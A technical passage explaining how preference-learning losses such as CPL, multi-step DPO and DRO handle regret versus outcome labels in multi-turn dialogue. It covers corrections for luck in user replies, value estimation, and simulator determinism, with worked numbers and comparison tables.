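*Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL; Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) turns regret preferences into a training loss. It starts from an agent that maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus. For this agent, Q − V equals α log π⋆(a|s), where α sets the strength of the bonus. Substituting this into the regret model gives a logistic loss on the difference between the two segments' summed log-probabilities, with later steps discounted if the rater discounts them.

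In an appendix, Hejna and colleagues derive a second version, for preferences based on a penalty for leaving a reference policy. Its loss uses log-ratios, and they describe it as "essentially a multi-step generalization of DPO". Without discounting, this is the M-DPO loss. Whether the loss is valid with random users therefore depends on what the labels mean, which cannot be determined from the code. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) also presents the regret model and this version of the loss.

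Strictly, the match requires raters to use soft values. The immediate answer after the ambiguous request and the brief answer after the clear one have log-ratios of +0.024 and −0.050, a difference of 0.074. Their ordinary regrets are 0 and 0.095, because the first is the best available reply and the second falls short of the full answer. A rater who uses ordinary regret would rank the two replies correctly but make the gap between them slightly too large.

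The substitution that gives the CPL loss doesn't require trajectories of equal length, because each log-ratio replaces the Q − V of its own turn and no constant is left over. Shi and colleagues say that the loss is limited to trajectories of equal length. Hejna and colleagues do define both segments to have the same length, and they use this in their convergence proof.

The entropy version has a practical problem with conversations of unequal length, though. A 100-token reply with an average probability of one half per token has a log-probability of about −69, so every extra reply lowers a conversation's total. Dividing by the reference policy's probabilities removes most of this effect. Under the optimal policy, the expected log-ratio of a reply is never negative.

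Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy given unlimited regret-based preferences that cover all possible segments. Real datasets omit some segments, so more than one policy can fit them. If the data compare only two of three possible replies and each wins half the time, a policy that gives those two replies probabilities of 0.5 each fits perfectly, but so does one that gives them 0.1 each and the third reply 0.8. To discourage policies like the second, the practical version of CPL multiplies the losing segment's total by a factor below 1, which favors policies that give the observed replies higher probabilities. The proof doesn't cover this modified loss.

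The main experiments used six simulated robot tasks. A well-trained agent's Q-function produced the labels, so they measured decisions by construction. With one comparison for every two segments, CPL beat the baselines on five of the six tasks. The benchmark normally hides the goal from the robot, but Hejna and colleagues made it visible because good regret labels required it. A hidden goal would be a source of chance, like a user's hidden profile.

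Results with human labels were mixed. On a simulated hopping task, CPL scored 109.1, against 88.6 for the better of two reward-learning methods. On a walking task, it scored 48.3, against 76.6. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking labels did not follow the regret model, because a single person produced them using preplanned rules. They named multi-turn dialogue as a promising use for CPL but did not test it.

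Mistaking decision labels for outcome labels is less harmful than the reverse. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a developer fits an ordinary reward model to regret-based labels, so that the model learns Q − V as if it were the reward. Hejna and colleagues prove that if the model learns Q − V exactly, maximizing it plus the entropy bonus gives the same optimal policy as the original reward. Treating outcome labels as decision labels has no such guarantee, as the −0.165 in the example shows.

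### Correcting for the chance term

If raters do judge outcomes, the developer can include luck in the model of their preferences. Let L be the sum of a conversation's log-ratios and C its chance term. With a shared start, the difference in utility is the difference in L + C, so the correct loss is

−log σ( L_w − L_l + C_w − C_l )

If the winning conversation was lucky, its chance term C_w is positive and accounts for part of the win, so less of the win is attributed to the model's replies. In the example, the corrected utility U − C of asking is 0.55 whether or not the user stays, so one fitted difference of 0.05 now matches both outcomes.

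Xiong and colleagues suggest this correction, which they call an adaptive margin, for chats with people or other language models. They propose training a network to predict soft values and then estimating the chance term by sampling, but they leave the method to future research. For each outside reply, the developer needs the soft value of the prefix it led to and the average soft value over other replies that could have come instead. The variance bound limits the size of C but doesn't give its value in a particular conversation, so it can't replace these estimates.

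The margin must be on the same scale as the rater's judgments. At k = 10, the chance terms are +4.5 and −5.5. A developer who used a tenth of those values, +0.45 and −0.55, would get a fitted difference of −0.17, about the same as with no margin. Fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model to the same rater's preferences and deriving the values from it would put the margin on the right scale.

An exact margin removes the bias but not the noise. At k = 10, each label depends almost entirely on luck, so it provides little information about the decision. It takes about 1,500 pairs to distinguish the correct difference of 0.5 from zero by two standard errors, compared with about 70 if raters judge decisions.

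If the labels come from numerical scores, the developer can avoid most of this noise by subtracting the chance term C from each score before drawing the label. When two conversations share a start, comparing their values of U − C is the same as comparing the decisions. The table gives the fitted difference at k = 10 when the estimate of C captures only part of the luck.

| Share of luck captured | Margin added to the loss | Scores corrected before labeling |
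|---|---|---|
| None | −0.165 | −0.165 |
| 60% | −0.21 | +0.16 |
| 80% | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| 90% | +0.19 | +0.47 |
| All | +0.50 | +0.50 |

In this example, a margin that captures 60 percent of the luck is slightly worse than no margin. Correcting the scores before comparing them is much less sensitive to errors in estimating the luck, but it isn't possible when a person has already compared the raw outcomes.

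### Learning the values

The value network in this proposal resembles one from Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), the method of Richemond and colleagues for single responses with a numerical reward, such as a thumbs up or down. No second response is available to cancel V(s), so DRO learns it together with the policy by minimizing

[ r(s,a) − V(s) − β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) ]²

The developer doesn't have to enforce any relationship between V and the policy. If the data cover every reply that the reference policy can give, all the errors are zero only when the policy is optimal and V is its soft value, because the policy's probabilities must add up to one, which leaves only one possible V(s). On the UltraFeedback dataset, with models of up to 3 billion parameters, DRO did significantly better than KTO, which uses the same kind of data but assumes one constant normalizer for all the prompts in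 a batch.

Richemond and colleagues also bound the damage from an inaccurate value estimate. Let V̂ be a fixed estimate, π_V the policy that training produces with it, V^{π_V} the value that would fit this policy best, and μ the policy that wrote the responses. Then

|log(π_V(a|s)/π⋆(a|s))| ≤ (2/β) max_{a′} |(V^{π_V}(s) − V̂(s)) (1 − π_V(a′|s)/μ(a′|s))|

The bound grows as β shrinks, so the same error could be five times as harmful at β = 0.1 as at β = 0.5. The bound's last factor is zero when the model being trained generated the responses. An error in the baseline then cancels on average, as in ordinary policy-gradient training, but it biases the update when the responses are stored ones from another model.

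In the running example, suppose the stored data contain equal numbers of answers and questions, each with its final utility. With the correct V(s) of 0.576, a model trained with DRO answers 52.5 percent of the time. If the developer instead holds the estimate at 0.5 below the correct value, the rate falls to 51.3 percent, and at 0.5 above, it rises to 69 percent. An estimate that is too high makes both replies seem worse than expected. Training then pushes the probabilities of both replies down, but they cannot both fall, so the gap between them widens.

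An error in the value estimates cancels out of the multi-turn margin if it is the same for every possible user reply, because C is a value minus an average of values. The harmful errors make good and bad user replies look too similar, so C captures only part of the luck.

The most direct extension of DRO to several turns would cause this error. It would replace r(s,a) at each turn with the reward plus V of the next prefix, and fit all the values together. Shrinking the differences between the next prefixes' values would then reduce the loss, because those differences appear in it as noise. In the example, joint fitting would put the value after a useful reply at 0.69 instead of 1. With the resulting margin, the fitted difference at k = 10 would remain −0.16, so the correction would achieve nothing. The usual remedy is to treat the next prefix's value as a fixed target while fitting the current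 turn.

Even with perfect values, estimating the average over other possible replies with a standard error of 0.5 at k = 10 takes about 100 sampled user replies. A simulator can supply these, but a log of real conversations contains only one reply for each exact prefix, so the developer would have to learn the average from similar conversations.

The developer now needs utilities, a value network and a way to sample outside replies, much of which DPO was meant to avoid. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between this approach and classical reinforcement learning becomes less clear. When numerical utilities are available, REFUEL's squared-error loss is simpler because it averages over the chance term without estimating it.

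### Making users and tools less random

The developer can instead try to make the chance term zero by controlling the environment. The simplest way is to cache tool outputs, so that the same call always returns the same result. Two branches that run the same search then get the same documents, so neither gains from a luckier result, and the model's later replies can be compared from identical prefixes.

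Caching doesn't help with the decision to search. Suppose a search is useful for 55 percent of similar requests, and the cache stores one result for each request. The result is now fixed, but the model still can't predict whether it will be useful. Across the dataset, searching wins and loses as often as before, so the bias is unchanged. The cache only moves the randomness from the tool call to a hidden property of the request. Cached results can also go out of date.

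Sharing a random seed between two branches is another way to reduce differences in luck. Suppose two wordings of a question get useful replies with probabilities 0.60 and 0.55, and the same random number decides both outcomes. The outcomes then differ in only 5 percent of pairs, and the better wording wins all of them. With independent draws, they differ in 49 percent of pairs, and the better wording wins 55 percent of those. The shared seed makes the ranking much clearer, but if the developer discards ties, the DPO loss has no finite optimum because the better wording wins every remaining pair.

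Using the same seed in both branches assumes that it has the same meaning in each, which is rarely true when a language model simulates the user. The simulator chooses each word from probabilities that depend on the whole conversation. Once the assistant's replies differ, the same random numbers select different words, and the two simulated users soon behave almost independently. A seed that selects the user's profile keeps the same meaning for longer, but it can't help when only one branch depends on the user, as in the choice between answering and asking.

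A deterministic simulator removes the chance term, but it changes the values. If the simulated user always gives the likeliest kind of reply, every question in the example gets a useful reply. Asking is then worth 1 instead of 0.55, and the optimal policy for the simulator asks 69 percent of the time. With real users, this policy is worth 0.53 after the penalty, less than the untrained model's 0.575. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the simulator asks 98 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the optimal policy with real users.

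This error can reverse if useful replies have hundreds of wordings, each with a low probability, while leaving is a single event with probability 0.45. Always choosing the most likely event would then make every user leave, so asking would be worth 0. Giving each simulated user a different profile and deterministic behavior restores the correct average, but the chance term returns because the model can't see the profile. The simulator may not be deterministic even at temperature 0, since agents' results on software problems still varied between runs at that setting.

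### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Decision labels | Raters who know how users usually respond | Raters reward luck or misjudge typical users |
| Margin for outcome labels | Values on the rater's scale and many alternative replies | Estimates capture only part of the luck |
| Corrected scores | Numerical utilities and the same value estimates | A person has already compared the raw outcomes |
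| Cached outputs or shared seeds | Control over tools and simulators | The branches make different calls or the replies diverge |
| Deterministic simulator | One fixed response to each conversation | The fixed response is not worth the average response |

Decision labels are most attractive when experts can judge a reply from the conversation so far, as in coaching or customer service. They are riskier when success depends on facts about users that the raters don't know. If scores are available and the developer can restore a conversation and sample the user's reply many times, correcting the scores is safer than adding a margin. Those samples also give a direct estimate of Q for the model's reply just before them, so the developer could train on that turn alone.
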